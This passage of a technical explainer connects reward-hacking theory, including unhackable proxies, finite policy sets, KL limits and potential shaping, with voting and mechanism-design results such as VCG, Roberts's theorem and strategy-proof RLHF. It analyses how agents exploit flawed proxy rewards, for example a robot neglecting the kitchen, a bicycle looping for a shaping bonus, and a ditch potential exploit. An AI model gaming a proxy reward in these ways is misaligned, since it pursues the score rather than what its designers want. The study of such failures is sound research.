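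More precise knowledge of the rooms' values can help. Suppose the designer knows that each room is worth between 1 and 2 points. Any two rooms are then worth at least as much as the third, so the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable on the eight plans, whatever the exact values are.

This guarantee disappears if the robot may clean each room with any probability. By the hacking theorem, a non-trivial proxy is then unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward. No proxy can be equivalent to two rewards that rank policies differently, so no non-trivial proxy is unhackable for both [1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1.01]. Prior knowledge therefore helps only if it determines how the true reward ranks every policy. The median rule requires much less prior knowledge, since the organisers need to know only that preferences are single-peaked, not where anyone's peak is.

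### Finite policy sets

Restricting the set of policies has a larger effect. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite set of policies (apart from an exception they overlooked), some non-trivial proxy is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. This result covers the set of all deterministic policies.

One can find such a proxy for a non-trivial true reward by gradually changing the true reward until every number in it has the opposite sign, while avoiding trivial rewards on the way. The final reward reverses every strict comparison between policies, so the order must change somewhere along the path. Returns change continuously, so two policies must tie before they can swap places. The reward at the first new tie can serve as the proxy, because it has lost at least one of the original distinctions but has not reversed any.

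We can start this process by raising the second reward for an agent with one state and three actions worth 2, 1 and 0. The order of the three deterministic policies stays the same until the second reward reaches 2, where the first two policies tie. The proxy [2, 2, 0] is therefore unhackable on these three policies, but raising the second reward any further makes the proxy hackable.

The original theorem required only that at least two policies in the set have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed that this is not enough and added the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, suppose the set contains only two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other. Every proxy must then rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent; reverse the ranking, which makes it hackable; or tie them, which makes it trivial.

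The same problem can occur with more policies. Suppose a robot cleans only the kitchen, and its three policies are to clean it never, half the time or always. As the robot cleans more often, every reward rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant, so a proxy is again trivial, hackable or equivalent to the true reward.

The error in the original proof concerned the path between the true reward and its opposite. We can treat rewards as points in space. If the visit counts lie on one line, the trivial rewards form a wall between the true reward and its opposite, and every path passes through it. If the visit counts don't lie on one line, the trivial rewards have at least two dimensions fewer than the space, like a pole in a room, and the path can go round them. The original proof left out the condition that the visit counts not lie on one line, which the 2026 paper describes as a minor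 omission because the condition is easy to meet.

It also shows that the theorem has no counterpart for errors in an agent's world model. Its example has two states, each with one action that earns 1 point and another that earns nothing. The policy set contains three policies, which pick the rewarded action in both states, in only one state and in neither. Every model ranks them in that order, whatever it predicts about where actions lead. All models are therefore equivalent, so there is no non-equivalent model, safe or unsafe. This particular failure is harmless because none of the models can mislead the agent.

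### How much room a finite set leaves

A guarantee that a safe proxy exists does not make it likely that a designer will find one. Suppose the true reward ranks finitely many policies strictly, from π₁, the best, to πₙ, the worst. A proxy with expected return J₂ is equivalent to it exactly when

J₂(π₁) > J₂(π₂) > … > J₂(πₙ).

Each of these inequalities is linear in the proxy's rewards. Together they define an open cone, so a proxy inside it stays inside when we multiply its rewards by a positive number or change them very slightly. A proxy is unhackable if it satisfies the same chain with some or all of the > signs replaced by equals signs. Every non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward therefore lies on the boundary of the cone.

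For example, if the robot's rooms are truly worth [1, 1.5, 2], its eight all-or-nothing plans have eight different returns. A proxy [x, y, z] ranks the plans in the same order exactly when x < y < z < x + y. Any proxy within 0.16 of each room's true value meets this condition. The proxy [1, 1, 1] lies on the boundary because it values the three rooms equally.

If we draw the three proxy rewards independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, the proxy is equivalent to the true reward about 0.7% of the time. When the robot can clean with any probability, the chance of equivalence is zero. Proxies on the boundary have zero probability in both cases. So when the true reward has no ties, the main benefit of a finite policy set is that equivalent proxies are easier to find.

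Ties in the true reward reverse this result. If all three rooms are truly worth 1, only the positive multiples of [1, 1, 1] are equivalent to the true reward, but a proxy can break ties without becoming hackable. A proxy is unhackable whenever no room has a negative value and no room is worth more than the other two together. The proxies that meet this condition, such as [1, 1.2, 0.9], fill a cone.

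A finite set can also be so large that it offers little protection. In the next table, the agent with three actions may choose them only with certain probabilities. The true rewards are again 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy matches the first and third.

| Allowed probabilities | Number of policies | Second rewards that make the proxy unhackable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 3 | From 0 to 2 |
| Multiples of 10% | 66 | From about 0.89 to 1.11 |
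| Multiples of 1% | 5,151 | From about 0.99 to 1.01 |
| Any | Infinitely many | Exactly 1 |

As the choice of probabilities becomes finer, the range of safe proxies shrinks towards the single value that the hacking theorem allows.

Some infinite sets of policies that contain no open set still allow unhackable proxies. Suppose the agent may either take the first action or mix the second and third in any proportion. The proxy [2, 0, 0] is then unhackable, because it ranks the first action above every mixture, as the true reward does, and ties the mixtures with one another. But if the agent may instead take the second action or mix the first and third, the same proxy is hackable, because a mixture that takes the first action 40% of the time earns 0.8 on both rewards, while the second action earns 1 on the true reward and 0 on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues also give an example of each kind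 and leave the general question open.

### Proxies that only merge policies

Designers often want a simpler version of the true reward, one that ignores some distinctions but adds none. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification if it keeps every tie in the true reward, never reverses a strict comparison and ties at least one pair of policies that the true reward ranks differently. Every simplification is unhackable, but some unhackable proxies are not simplifications. On the eight plans, [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1], because it assigns different values to the attic and the kitchen, which the true reward values equally.

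Leaving one room out of a proxy can make it hackable, even if the rewards for the other rooms are correct. If a proxy gives the same reward to two plans that differ only in the attic, the attic's reward must be 0, so the proxy ignores the attic in all other plans too. Skalse and colleagues compare this to flattening a cube into a square. Suppose the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 2]. Dropping the attic gives [0, 1.5, 2], which is hackable because it ranks the kitchen alone above the attic and bedroom together, while the true reward ranks them the other way. The proxy [0, 1, 1], which also ignores the difference between the bedroom and the kitchen, is a simplification.

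"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives a test for whether a non-trivial simplification exists on a finite policy set. Let D be the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ, and let E be the number of independent directions in which the visit counts of policies with equal true returns differ. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when E is at most D − 2. A proxy that keeps every tie must be constant in E directions, which leaves D − E dimensions to choose from. Rescaling or reversing the true reward uses one of them, and a simplification needs at least one more.

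As printed, the theorem counts independent visit-count vectors instead of independent differences between them, which can make D one too large. The theorem then wrongly implies that a non-trivial simplification exists for two policies that the true reward ranks strictly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects only the theorem on unhackable proxies, but the same pair of policies is a counterexample to both theorems.

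For the eight plans, D is 3. With the true reward [1, 1.5, 2], no plans tie, so E is 0 and simplifications exist. With [1, 1, 1], the attic ties with the bedroom and the bedroom ties with the kitchen, so E is 2 and no simplifications exist.

Skalse and colleagues examine a smaller example in which an agent starts in a left or right room with equal probability. At each step it chooses which room to be in next, and the discount factor is ½. It has four deterministic policies: go to the left room and stay there, go to the right room and stay there, stay wherever it starts, or switch rooms at every step.

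Suppose the agent earns 0 for staying in the left room, 1 for staying in the right room and 3 for moving from left to right. The table shows what happens as the reward for moving from right to left increases from its true value of 1.

| Policy | Reward of 1 (true) | Reward of 2 | Reward of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go right | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Switch | 4 | 5 | 6 |

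With a reward of 2, going left ties with staying and the other comparisons stay the same, so this proxy is a simplification. With a reward of 3, going left beats staying, so the proxy is hackable. Lowering the reward to 0 makes switching tie with going right, which is another simplification.

Four policies have 24 strict orderings, but Skalse and colleagues found by computer that reward functions can produce only 12 of them. The reason is that the returns always satisfy

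go left + go right = 1.5 × stay + 0.5 × switch.

In the true column, for example, both sides equal 3.5. The equation rules out the eight orderings that rank going left and going right both above or both below the other two policies. It also rules out four orderings in which the two kinds of policy alternate. If going left came first, followed by switching, going right and staying, we could rescale the returns so that switching earned 1 and staying earned 0. The right-hand side would then be 0.5, but the left-hand side would be more than 1. Swapping going left and going right, reversing the order, or doing both gives the other three.

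The equation also limits which policies a proxy can tie. If a proxy gives three of the four policies the same return, the fourth must have that return too, and the proxy is trivial. If the true reward already ties two of the policies, it has no non-trivial simplification, because D is 2 and E is 1.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Instead of allowing only a few policies, a designer can require the agent to stay close to a reference policy that already behaves acceptably. A common measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. In a state s, the divergence of a policy π from the reference policy π₀ is

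the sum, over all actions a, of π(a | s) × log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the probability that π takes action a in state s. The divergence is zero if the two policies have the same action probabilities in that state and positive otherwise.

Suppose the reference policy gives every action a positive probability, and the agent may use any policy whose divergence from it is within a fixed positive limit in every state. The divergence is zero at the reference policy and changes continuously with the action probabilities, since the formula never divides by zero. The limit therefore allows every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to the reference policy's. These policies form an open set, so the hacking theorem applies however small the limit is. The same argument works if the limit applies to the average divergence over a run.

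For example, suppose the reference policy cleans each of the three rooms half the time. As shown earlier, the proxy [1, 1, 0] wrongly favours a policy that cleans the attic and bedroom one percentage point more often each and the kitchen four points less often. The new policy's divergence from the reference, summed over the three rooms, is only about 0.0036 with natural logarithms. Halving all three changes reduces the divergence to about a quarter and halves the loss, but the proxy still ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

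The argument fails if the reference policy never takes some action in a given state. Any policy that might take that action has infinite divergence in that state, so any finite limit excludes the action. If the reference policy is deterministic, no other policy stays within a finite limit in every state, so there are no two policies to compare.

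## Paying people to report truthfully, and whether rewards can do the same

Organisers who cannot count on single-peaked preferences have another way to avoid a dictatorship, which is to charge people for the result. In the standard model, which Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, set out, each person has a value v(a), measured in money, for every alternative a. If a wins and she pays t, her utility is

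v(a) − t.

Economists call utility of this form quasi-linear. The values can be any numbers, so people can still rank the alternatives in any order. But an outcome now includes payments as well as the winning alternative, and quasi-linearity restricts how people can rank these outcomes.

Suppose there are three alternatives and a person pays either 0 or 1. This gives six combinations of alternative and payment, which she could rank in 720 ways without ties. Only 30 of these rankings fit quasi-linear utility. For example, she must prefer to pay less for the same alternative, and if she prefers A to B when both are free, she must also prefer A when both cost 1. If people could rank the combinations in any way, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply to them, and only dictatorships would be strategy-proof. Money therefore helps for the same reason as single-peakedness, because quasi-linear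 utility restricts the preferences people can have.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

The best-known payment scheme combines ideas that William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves published between 1961 and 1973. Everybody reports a value for each alternative, and the alternative with the highest total wins. Each person then pays for the loss she causes the others, which is the highest total they could have had without her minus their total under the actual winner.

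| | A | B | C | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | 12 | 7 |

B wins with a total of 13. Without person 2, the totals would be 10, 7 and 8, so A would win and the other two would have 10 between them. Under B they have only 7, so person 2 pays 3. Without person 3, the totals would be 10, 6 and 8, so person 3 pays 10 − 6 = 4. Person 1 pays nothing, because B would win without her too.

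To see why nobody can gain by lying, let v(a) be a person's true value for a, let O(a) be the total the others report for a, and let M be the highest value of O. If a wins, she pays M − O(a), so her utility is

v(a) + O(a) − M.

Her report cannot change M or O, so she wants the alternative with the highest v(a) + O(a). That alternative wins if she reports her true values. Honesty is therefore at least as good for her as any lie, whatever the others report.

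In effect, the others' reports give each person a price list, and the mechanism selects her best buy.

| | Prices of A, B, C | Value minus price for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 13, 0, 5 | −3, 0, −1 |
| Person 2 | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 2 |
| Person 3 | 0, 4, 2 | 0, 3, 2 |

Person 1 could make A win by reporting a value of 14 for it, but she would pay 13 for something worth 10 to her. The same payments would deter the flatmate who lied about film B. She would pay 5 for film A, which is worth 10 to her, for a net gain of 5. If she reported honestly, she would get film B, worth 6 to her, and pay nothing.

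The guarantee covers only people who lie alone. If persons 2 and 3 both report a value of 20 for B, B would still win if either one's report were removed, so neither pays anything.

### When money matters differently to people

The proof relies on quasi-linearity, which Ma and colleagues call a strong assumption. Limited budgets violate it, and so can attitudes to risk. Suppose person 2 has only 2 to spend. If she reports honestly, B wins and she owes 3. The best option she can afford is C, at a price of 2. She can get it by reporting a value of 4 for B instead of 6. The totals for A, B and C are then 10, 11 and 12, so C wins.

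Utility does not have to fall in a straight line as payments rise. Ma and colleagues show that the mechanism can work as long as the extra amount a person would pay for A over B does not depend on how much she is already paying for B. Small violations of this condition can leave only dictatorships. Suppose each pound a person pays lowers her utility by 1 unit under some alternatives and 1.01 under others, with any combination possible, and she can place any value on each alternative. If at least three alternatives can win and the rule does not use chance, every strategy-proof rule then has a dictator, who picks her favourite alternative given a fixed list of prices. The result holds for any two different amounts in place of 1 and 1.01, however close.

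### Roberts's theorem

Even with quasi-linear utility, payments allow only one family of rules. In 1979 the economist Kevin Roberts proved that if at least three alternatives can win, the rule does not use chance and people's values can be any numbers, then a strategy-proof rule must choose the alternative a that maximises

k₁v₁(a) + k₂v₂(a) + … + kₙvₙ(a) + C(a).

Here vᵢ(a) is person i's value for a. The weights k₁ to kₙ are fixed in advance. None is negative, and at least one is positive. C(a) is a fixed bonus for a and can be negative. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism has equal weights and no bonuses, and a dictatorship gives all the weight to one person.

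In the example, doubling person 1's weight changes the totals to 20, 13 and 16, so A wins. She pays the others' loss divided by her weight, which is 13/2 = 6.5. With equal weights and a bonus of 2 for C, the totals are 10, 13 and 14, so C wins.

Many reasonable rules fall outside this family. Suppose the organisers want to protect whoever does worst, so they choose the alternative whose lowest value is highest. In the example, the lowest values for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 4, so C wins. If person 1's values were 0, 5 and 20 instead, the lowest would be 0, 5 and 4, so B would win.

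No payments can make this rule strategy-proof. If two of person 1's reports led to the same winner at different prices, she would choose the cheaper report, so her price for each alternative must depend only on what the others report. With her original values, C wins. C is worth 4 to her and B is worth 0, so she will report truthfully only if C costs at most 4 more than B. With the other values, B wins. B is worth 5 to her and C is worth 20, so C must cost at least 15 more than B. The price difference cannot be both at most 4 and at least 15.

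Roberts's theorem, like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, can fail if preferences are restricted further. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) gives an example with two people whose values for the options A, B and C lie between 0 and 1. The rule deducts 1.5 from A's total and picks the option with the highest total, except that C always wins if the first person values it at least 0.5 above B. With suitable payments, this rule is strategy-proof, although it does not maximise any weighted sum with bonuses. Auctions also restrict values, for instance when bidders care only about what they receive. *No truthful mechanism can be better than n approximate* (2017) notes that some truthful auctions of several identical items outperform every mechanism of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves type.

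### Weighted sums and equivalent rewards

On an open policy set, the hacking theorem leaves only proxies that are positive multiples of the true reward plus a trivial reward. The sums in Roberts's theorem have a similar form. With one person and no bonuses, they are positive multiples of her values.

The similarity weakens when there are bonuses or more people. Scaling a reward or adding a trivial one doesn't change how it ranks policies, but doubling one person's weight made A win instead of B, and a bonus made C win. The organisers therefore still have real choices under Roberts's theorem about whose values count for more, while the designer has none under the hacking theorem.

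A closer connection lies in what the payments do. Under any of Roberts's rules, a person with positive weight kᵢ can face payments that make her utility equal to

(the weighted sum plus bonus) / kᵢ − (a term set by the others' reports).

Her utility is then a positive multiple of what the rule maximises, minus an amount she cannot affect. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) describes this as identifying each person's utility with the objective. In the hacking theorem's terms, the payments give everyone an objective equivalent to the rule's.

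### Money that has to leave the group

In the example, persons 2 and 3 pay a total of 7, and somebody outside the group has to keep it. Suppose the organisers instead split it equally among the three people, so that each gets 7/3 back. Person 2 can then gain by reporting 4 for B and 2 for C instead of her true values of 6 and 4. B still wins, by 11 to 10, and she still pays 3. But person 3's payment rises from 4 to 6, so the total rises to 9 and person 2's share rises to 3.

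Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that no refund solves this problem in general. With quasi-linear utility and unrestricted values, no strategy-proof mechanism can always both choose the alternative with the highest total value and have payments that sum to zero.

A case with two people shows why. As *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) explains, every strategy-proof mechanism that always picks the highest total must be a Groves mechanism. Such a mechanism charges each person an amount that depends only on the others' reports, minus the others' total value for the winner. If two people's payments sum to zero, then

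(amount set by the second person's report) + (amount set by the first person's report) = highest total value.

Now suppose they must decide whether to build a shared fence. Each would either gain 2 or lose 1 from it. The highest total value is 4 if both gain, 1 if only one gains, and 0 if neither does, because then they don't build it. If the equation held in all four cases, the totals for "both gain" and "neither gains" would add up to the same number as the totals for "only the first gains" and "only the second gains", since each sum contains the same four amounts. But the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 2, so the equation can't hold in all four cases.

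Balancing the budget therefore reduces the total value people get. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2016) proves that a strategy-proof rule with balanced payments must ignore at least one person's values if it treats all alternatives alike and does not use chance. This person, called a sink, can receive whatever the others pay. If person 2 is the sink in the example, the other two people's values for the alternatives total 10, 7 and 8, so A wins. Person 1 pays 7 to person 2. The payments balance, but the three people get a total value of 10 instead of 13.

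Ignoring one person matters less in large groups. Nath and Sandholm show that under the best such rule, the worst-case loss per person for n people shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In their experiments with real data, the loss under a simple randomized rule was 5 to 100 times smaller than the worst case.

Organisers can also settle for a weaker guarantee, that honesty is best on average when the others are honest. If everybody knows how likely each possible set of values is, mechanisms from the 1970s can provide this guarantee while achieving both the highest total value and a balanced budget. But according to *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms*, some people may be worse off taking part in them than staying out.

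### What a payment would correct in a reward

To describe the mechanism in terms of reward design, we can treat a person's own values as a proxy for the total. Person 1's values are a terrible proxy because they rank the alternatives A, C, B, the exact reverse of the total's ranking of B, C, A. The table shows how her payment corrects this.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's values | 10 | 0 | 4 |
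| Plus the others' values | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Minus a fixed term | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Her utility | −3 | 0 | −1 |

Her utility is now the total value minus 13, so it ranks the alternatives exactly as the total does.

A designer could correct a proxy reward in the same way, by adding the difference between the true reward and the proxy. For the cleaning robot with the proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward [1, 1, 1], the correction is one point for cleaning the kitchen. Giving an agent this extra reward is easier than paying a person, because the designer needs no money and the agent does not have to agree to take part. But working out the correction is difficult. In the mechanism, persons 2 and 3 report the values in the second row, whereas a designer who cannot state the true reward has no such report.

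Applying the mechanism to the designer herself does not help either. She is the only participant, so she causes no loss to anyone else and her payment is always zero. She has no reason to lie, but she still does not know what to report.

*Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (Curry, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) brings the two subjects closest together. In its model, several people each have a reward function over the same states and actions. They take no actions themselves but report these functions to a mechanism, which carries out the policy that maximises a weighted sum of the reported rewards plus a bonus for each state and action. Payments of the kind in Roberts's theorem make honest reports optimal. With a single state, the model reduces to an ordinary choice among alternatives.

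Curry and colleagues use payments because the mechanism needs people's true reward functions to achieve its goal, and people who know their reward functions may misreport them. The designer can pursue a different goal of her own, such as raising revenue, by adjusting the weights and bonuses. In experiments on sequential auctions, task scheduling and grid navigation, this approach did better on such goals than the standard mechanism, which has equal weights and no bonuses.

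The guarantee of honesty also depends on finding the best policy. Suppose an algorithm overlooks B in the earlier example and selects C, which has a total of 12. Person 3's utility is the total minus 10, so she gets 2 instead of the 3 she would get under B. If some exaggerated report leads the algorithm to find B, she gains by lying. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* studies mechanisms that rely on such algorithms, and its proof of truthfulness applies when the algorithm maximises the objective. Reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy, so a mechanism that uses it to choose policies may lose its guarantee. Payments can still matter when an agent's reward comes from people's reports, as when raters judge an AI system's answers.

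### Reward shaping

The fixed term in each person's utility, M, controls how much money changes hands without affecting her incentives. Without it, the organisers would pay each person the others' total under B, which is 13 for person 1, 7 for person 2 and 6 for person 3, or 26 in all. Subtracting the fixed terms of 13, 10 and 10 means the organisers instead receive 7 overall.

Reinforcement learning has a similar term. Tasks often give rewards rarely or late, which slows learning, so designers add extra rewards to guide the agent. This practice, called reward shaping, can backfire. In slides on the main paper about shaping, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because of a badly designed bonus.

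Suppose a bicycle starts at a far point, one move from a near point and two moves from its goal. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every move from the far point to the near point, with no penalty for moving back. Riding back and forth then earns the bonus repeatedly.

The alternative is the potential shaping described earlier, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Let the potential Φ be 1 at the far point, 2 at the near point and 0 at the goal. Moving from far to near then adds 0.8 to the reward, and moving back subtracts 1.1.

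| Policy | Return from the task alone | With the one-way bonus | With potential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride to the goal | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Ride back and forth forever | 0 | About 5.3 | −1 |

The one-way bonus makes riding back and forth better than riding to the goal. Potential shaping lowers the return of both policies by 1, the potential of the starting point, so riding to the goal is still better by 0.9.

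Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that, without further assumptions about the environment, potential shaping and positive scaling are the only changes to a reward that are sure to leave the optimal policies unchanged.

Shaping can still change how an agent learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes Eric Wiewiora's result for agents that keep a table of estimated values for each action in each state. Under common ways of choosing actions, shaping such an agent's reward has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to its initial estimates for each state s. The agent therefore gets a head start from a good potential but may learn more slowly with a poor one.

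### The term that nobody can influence

The starting potential is comparable to the fixed term M, although the comparison rests only on the two formulas. A voter's report does not affect what the others report, and a policy does not affect where the agent starts, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes in its account of shaping. Subtracting either term therefore changes the size of the payoff but not which choice is best.

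The two subjects also have similar uniqueness results. Nath and Sandholm use a property called revenue equivalence, which means that if two payment rules make the same choice rule strategy-proof, each person's payments under them differ only by an amount that depends on the others' reports. For rewards, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the returns of two reward functions differ by the same constant on every run from a given state exactly when the functions differ by potential shaping with a suitable potential at that state.

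Both guarantees fail if people or agents can influence the extra term. When the organisers returned the payments in equal shares, person 2 could increase her refund by lying. Shaping can fail in the same way when a task ends. Bahrpeyma explains that the potential of the final state must not depend on the agent's actions, and designers usually ensure this by setting it to zero. Suppose the bicycle's task also ends if it rides from the far point into a ditch, and the designer gives the ditch a potential of 5. Riding into the ditch then earns 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5, far more than the −0.1 for reaching the goal.

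The comparison leaves out the others' total value, which is the part of the payment that changes people's behaviour. Potential shaping has no equivalent, so a proxy that ranks two policies in the wrong order still does so after shaping. The cleaning robot's proxy [1, 1, 0] will therefore undervalue the kitchen under any potential. Bahrpeyma distinguishes shaping, which adds to a task reward, from methods that replace that reward with a learned or generated one. The guarantee that shaping preserves the original task does not cover such replacements.

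Shaping may still help a designer inspect a proxy. Rewards that differ only by shaping can look very different, and some are easier to understand than others. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* trains a neural network to supply the potential, searching for an easily understood reward function that ranks policies in the same order. A designer who examines the simpler version may notice a mistake, such as the missing kitchen, but only if she knows what she wants.

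## Training from human raters, where both theorems apply

Nobody can write down a formula for how good a chatbot's answer is, so developers often ask people to judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, which predicts a score for any answer. They then train a language model to give answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the hacking theorem's terms, prompts are states, answers are actions and the reward model supplies the proxy.

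Raters who know how developers combine their choices may misreport their preferences to steer the language model, which is the problem in the voting theorem. The model may also learn to give answers that score well but that the raters would not want, as in the hacking theorem.

### One dishonest rater

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* models the raters' side. Each of k raters compares n pairs of answers. Every answer has known features, such as accuracy and humour, and a rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features. The weights differ between raters. Choices are noisy, and a rater picks answer x over answer y with probability

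e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)),

where r(x) and r(y) are her rewards for the two answers. She therefore picks an answer worth 1 more to her about 73% of the time. A dishonest rater chooses as if she had different weights. The designer wants the policy with the highest welfare, which is the average of the raters' true expected returns.

One existing method estimates every rater's weights and looks for the policy with the highest total return, making some allowance for estimation errors. The table gives the paper's example of a rater who gains by lying, assuming perfect estimates. The first answer has ½ a unit each of accuracy and humour, and the second has ¾ of a unit of accuracy and no humour.

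| | Weights on accuracy, humour | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest | 1, 0 | ½ | ¾ |
| Rater 2, honest | 0, 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Honest total | 1, 1 | 1 | ¾ |
| Rater 1, dishonest | 1, −1 | 0 | ¾ |
| Total after the lie | 1, 0 | ½ | ¾ |

Rater 1 doesn't care about humour, but if she pretends to dislike it, she gets the second answer and raises her return from ½ to ¾. The paper shows that a rater can also manipulate a method that maximises the return of the worst-off rater.

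One dishonest rater can destroy nearly all of the available welfare. Suppose nine of ten raters put a weight of 1 on accuracy, the tenth puts a weight of 1 on humour, nobody cares about length, and the method accepts weights of up to 9. One answer has only 10 units of accuracy, so it is worth 90 in total. Another has 0.1 units of humour and 10.1 units of length, so it is worth 0.1. If the tenth rater reports a weight of 9 on length and none on humour, the second answer wins with a reported total of 90.9, so she gains 0.1 while the other nine lose 90 between them.

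The lie works because the nine honest raters have weights far below the limit. If each of them put a weight of 9 on accuracy, the first answer would score 810 and the lie would fail.

### The price of strategy-proof training

The paper's Theorem 3.5 covers every strategy-proof training method. If the best policy has a welfare of about 1, the method's worst-case loss is at least (k − 1)/k. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule.

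An election with k voters can be treated as a task with one state, in which each voter is a rater and each alternative is an action. A rater's reward is 1 for her favourite, just under 1 for her second choice and close to 0 for everything else, with small differences that preserve her ranking. The voting rule elects whichever action the training method selects for these raters. If no rater can gain by lying to the training method, no voter can gain by lying under the voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that the rule is a dictatorship or has at most two possible winners.

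Either case can be very bad for the group. Suppose the rule is a dictatorship, the dictator ranks A first and B second, and everybody else ranks B first and A last. The rule elects A, which has an average reward of 1/k, although B's average is close to 1. If only two alternatives can win, suppose instead that all voters have the same ranking, with two other alternatives at the top. The winner's average reward is then close to 0. This second case needs at least four alternatives, which the proof can always supply. (The printed proof asks for four raters instead, apparently by mistake.)

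With two raters, a strategy-proof method can therefore lose half of the available welfare. With ten, it can lose nine tenths. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because the bound does not depend on n. These are worst cases, however, and a dictatorship does no harm when the raters all agree.

The printed proof has a gap for methods that use chance. It relies on the claim that a strategy-proof rule must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules with two possible winners, but Gibbard's theorem also allows other rules that depend on one voter's ballot, such as picking a rater at random and tossing a coin between her first and second choices. In the proof's example, each rater has a different favourite and they all share a second choice. With ten raters, the coin-toss rule achieves about 55% of the best welfare there, above the supposed limit of 10%. The same rule falls to 10% in an example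 where the shared choice comes third and is worth nearly as much as the first two. The bound may therefore hold, but the proof needs more than one example.

### The pessimistic median

The same paper proposes a method that does better under an extra assumption. It takes four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from her own comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the weights she reported.
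3. For every way of picking one point from each region, take the median weight on each feature separately.
4. Score each policy by its lowest return under any of these medians, and select the policy with the highest score.

The extra assumption is that the average features that policies can produce form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions, so the model can have more or less of any feature without affecting the others. If the estimates are exact, training pushes each feature as high as possible when its median weight is positive and as low as possible when it is negative. In effect, the raters hold a separate majority vote on each feature, so exaggerating a weight changes nothing. This makes the method strategy-proof for the same reason as the club's separate votes on Kim and Lee.

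The assumption excludes ordinary trade-offs, such as the one between brevity and detail. Suppose only the two answers in the earlier table are available, and three raters have weights on accuracy and humour of (1, 0.4), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0). The median weight is 0.4 for both qualities, so the first answer scores 0.4 and the second 0.3. The first rater slightly prefers the second answer, by 0.75 to 0.7. If she reports a weight of 0 on humour, the median for humour falls to 0 and the second answer wins by 0.3 to 0.2.

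Even with the box, the method is only approximately strategy-proof when it has to estimate the weights. An estimation error can give a small weight the wrong sign, so a rater may gain by exaggerating it. The paper bounds this gain, and the bound falls with the square root of the number of comparisons the rater makes, so making four times as many halves it. The bound rises with the number of features and with gaps in what her comparisons cover. Most methods of this kind need data only on what the best policy would do, but here the data must cover every policy, because a lie could lead training to any of them.

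The second bound is on lost welfare and has two parts. The first comes from using the median instead of the mean and shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. The second comes from estimation errors and is proportional to the number of raters divided by the square root of the number of comparisons each makes. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

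The first part shrinks only if the median approaches the mean as more raters join. This happens when weights are spread symmetrically, but the proof assumes it always does. Suppose two thirds of raters give humour a weight of −1 and the rest give it 5. The mean is 1, so the group as a whole would benefit from more humour. The median stays at −1 however many raters take part, so the method removes as much humour as it can.

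### Separate votes on each question

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, have raters vote on questions instead of features, which removes the need for a box. They also assume linear rewards, and each question has two possible answers. A rater wants every question settled her way, so she has no reason to lie if extra votes for an answer never make it less likely. If there were three or more answers that raters could rank in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply even to a single question.

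One such rule is a random dictatorship that draws a new rater for each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single trained model can reproduce the rule's average results, exactly or as closely as one likes. But the rule ignores how strongly raters feel. Suppose nine raters each prefer one answer by 1 point and the tenth rater prefers the other by 10. The second answer is better in total, yet the rule picks it only 10% of the time, which is worse for the group than tossing a coin. The researchers prove that the worst-case loss has no limit. They found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where such lopsided preferences did not arise.

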